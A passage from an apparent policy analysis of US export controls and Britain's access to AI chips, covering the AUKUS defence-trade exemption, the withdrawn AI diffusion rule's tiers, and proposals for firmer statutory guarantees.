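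The statute explains part of the difference. It required officials to provide an exemption, and in the final rule they treated its wording as binding even when companies asked for more. They refused to add Canada or to extend the main exemption beyond the three countries' territory, because Congress had included neither in section 38(l).

But the Trump administration also had its own reasons to keep the exemption. It wanted to sell more weapons, hundreds of organisations were already using the new procedure, and Britain and Australia had changed their own rules in return. Tier 1 had no such users by May 2025, and officials saw the rule that contained it as an obstacle to American sales. An administration hostile to AUKUS would be a better test of the statute. It could greatly weaken the exemption without going to Congress, by adding technologies to the excluded list or approving fewer users.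 The department has promised to review the list every year for the first five years, and changes take effect through a notice in the Federal Register.

The dual-use half of the arrangement is less secure. In April 2024 BIS removed many of its licence requirements for military and dual-use goods going to Australia and Britain, but it did so under its general powers, without a mandate from Congress like the one in section 38(l). BIS could therefore reverse those changes, as it reversed the diffusion rule. It is harder to establish what has happened to them since January 2025. Neither half guarantees access to AI chips. H100s are controlled under the EAR, so the State Department's exemption does not cover them.

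### Fragile, robust or never a privilege

Lawyers who advise exporters give good reasons to think such privileges are fragile. After the withdrawal announcement, the law firm Jenner & Block said in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that the administration might use new chip restrictions as leverage in trade talks and other negotiations. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier, reviewed 2025 and the first half of 2026 and observed that Washington had once used export controls mainly for national security but was increasingly using them as a foreign policy tool. If that is right, Britain's access to chips could come to depend on disputes over food standards or the digital services tax.

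The draft of early 2026 would have given Washington the power to withhold chips from British buyers, but the White House stopped it, mainly out of concern for American exports. Washington has not yet used access to chips to put pressure on Britain. When American officials were frustrated enough to suspend the technology deal in December 2025, they left chip sales alone. They had no enforced licence requirement to use as leverage, and imposing one would have hurt Nvidia too.

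The argument that mutual interest will preserve close allies' access to US technology, whatever the rules are, fits Britain badly. Its best support is the Carnegie Endowment's point that American companies need allies' electricity and Washington needs allies' controls on chipmaking equipment. Britain is short of power and has no comparable equipment to control. Access within Britain has still been unbroken, which is consistent with the argument's conclusion.

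Britain's access to chips at home seems to depend less on its alliance with the United States than on Washington's belief that few chips are diverted through Britain. Switzerland is not a US military ally, and BIS left it out of Tier 1, yet Swiss companies can now buy chips on the same terms as British ones. Brazil had the same freedom in December 2024 and lost it because the commerce secretary judged the risk of diversion too high. Britain's access could therefore last through many changes of administration, though one large smuggling case in London could end it.

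Others doubt that Tier 1 was ever a privilege, because it required licensing for what had been unrestricted. Glueck of Oracle and analysts at Rhodium made similar criticisms of the rule, and they were right about domestic purchases.

The freedom buyers had in December 2024 was not secure, and Brazil stood to lose it under the diffusion rule. Once Washington requires a licence from everybody, an exemption is valuable even to a buyer who never needed one before. Without Britain's exemption, Nscale would have had to go through validation to build its Loughton data centre.

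Britain's access at home survived this change of administration, but everything that depended on the tiers ended with them. Little more can be concluded from one case in which most of the duties never took effect. If Tier 1 had operated for three years, British cloud companies might have built their business plans on it and lobbied to keep it, as users of the AUKUS exemption presumably would for theirs. The Trump administration also withdrew the rule to satisfy American companies and second-tier governments. Nobody involved was trying to take anything from Britain, so the episode is weak evidence of how its access would hold up if someone did.

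### Proposals for firmer access

A statute modelled on the AUKUS exemption might provide a firmer guarantee of access to chips by requiring BIS to exempt purchases by vetted companies in named allied countries. A British cloud company could then build data centres in Singapore on the same terms as an American one, and a new administration could not end the exemption by announcement alone.

Congress would probably want something in return. Section 38(l) depended on certification, and a similar law for chips might require Britain to copy American controls on China, including new ones it had no part in writing. Such a law would also be slow to change. Officials could not add Canada to the AUKUS exemption when a commenter asked, and a chip law that named today's products or allies would go out of date sooner than one about submarines. It is also unclear why Congress would pass one, since British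 companies can already buy chips at home and American companies benefit from the licence requirement abroad.

Other American proposals would leave the rules with BIS. Carnegie proposed a larger favoured group that governments could negotiate to join. This might have made membership easier to predict, but it would have reduced Britain's advantage over the European countries outside Tier 1. Senators Warren and Rounds wanted to preserve incentives to keep frontier training capacity in the United States. Those incentives would work against Britain however friendly the two governments are.

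A company or trade body that commented on the AUKUS rule proposed an open licence for sending unclassified defence goods on to allies, such as NATO members, with approval from the sending country rather than Washington. The State Department declined, saying that Congress had meant to ease trade among the three partners, not onward sales to others. A similar arrangement for chips would let a British regulator approve Nscale's shipments to Malaysia. Washington would then have to trust another government to detect diversion, when it has just decided that its own licensing officers should review each of these sales.

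Another commenter proposed a group of companies from allied countries to advise the US government on its rules. The department replied that this was outside the scope of the rule. Such a group would let British companies give their views but not vote on the rules, which may be the most that the US government would accept.

British proposals have focused on reducing dependence on other countries' computing power, chiefly through a planned expansion of public supercomputers. Ministers can decide who uses a publicly owned supercomputer and for what, but the US foreign direct product rule still applies to its chips. Even a processor designed in Britain and manufactured in Taiwan would normally fall under the rule, and using Huawei's chips carries a separate legal risk.

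Britain could reduce the risk more cheaply by installing chips while it needs no licence for them. Washington could not easily remove a working cluster from Bristol, even if a new rule stopped further deliveries. It could still restrict what the owner does with the chips, as it did in November 2026 for data centres that serve Chinese-owned customers. The owner would also need replacements within a few years. A British company that bought early to avoid a future licence requirement would pay for chips that lose value while it waits for a grid connection.
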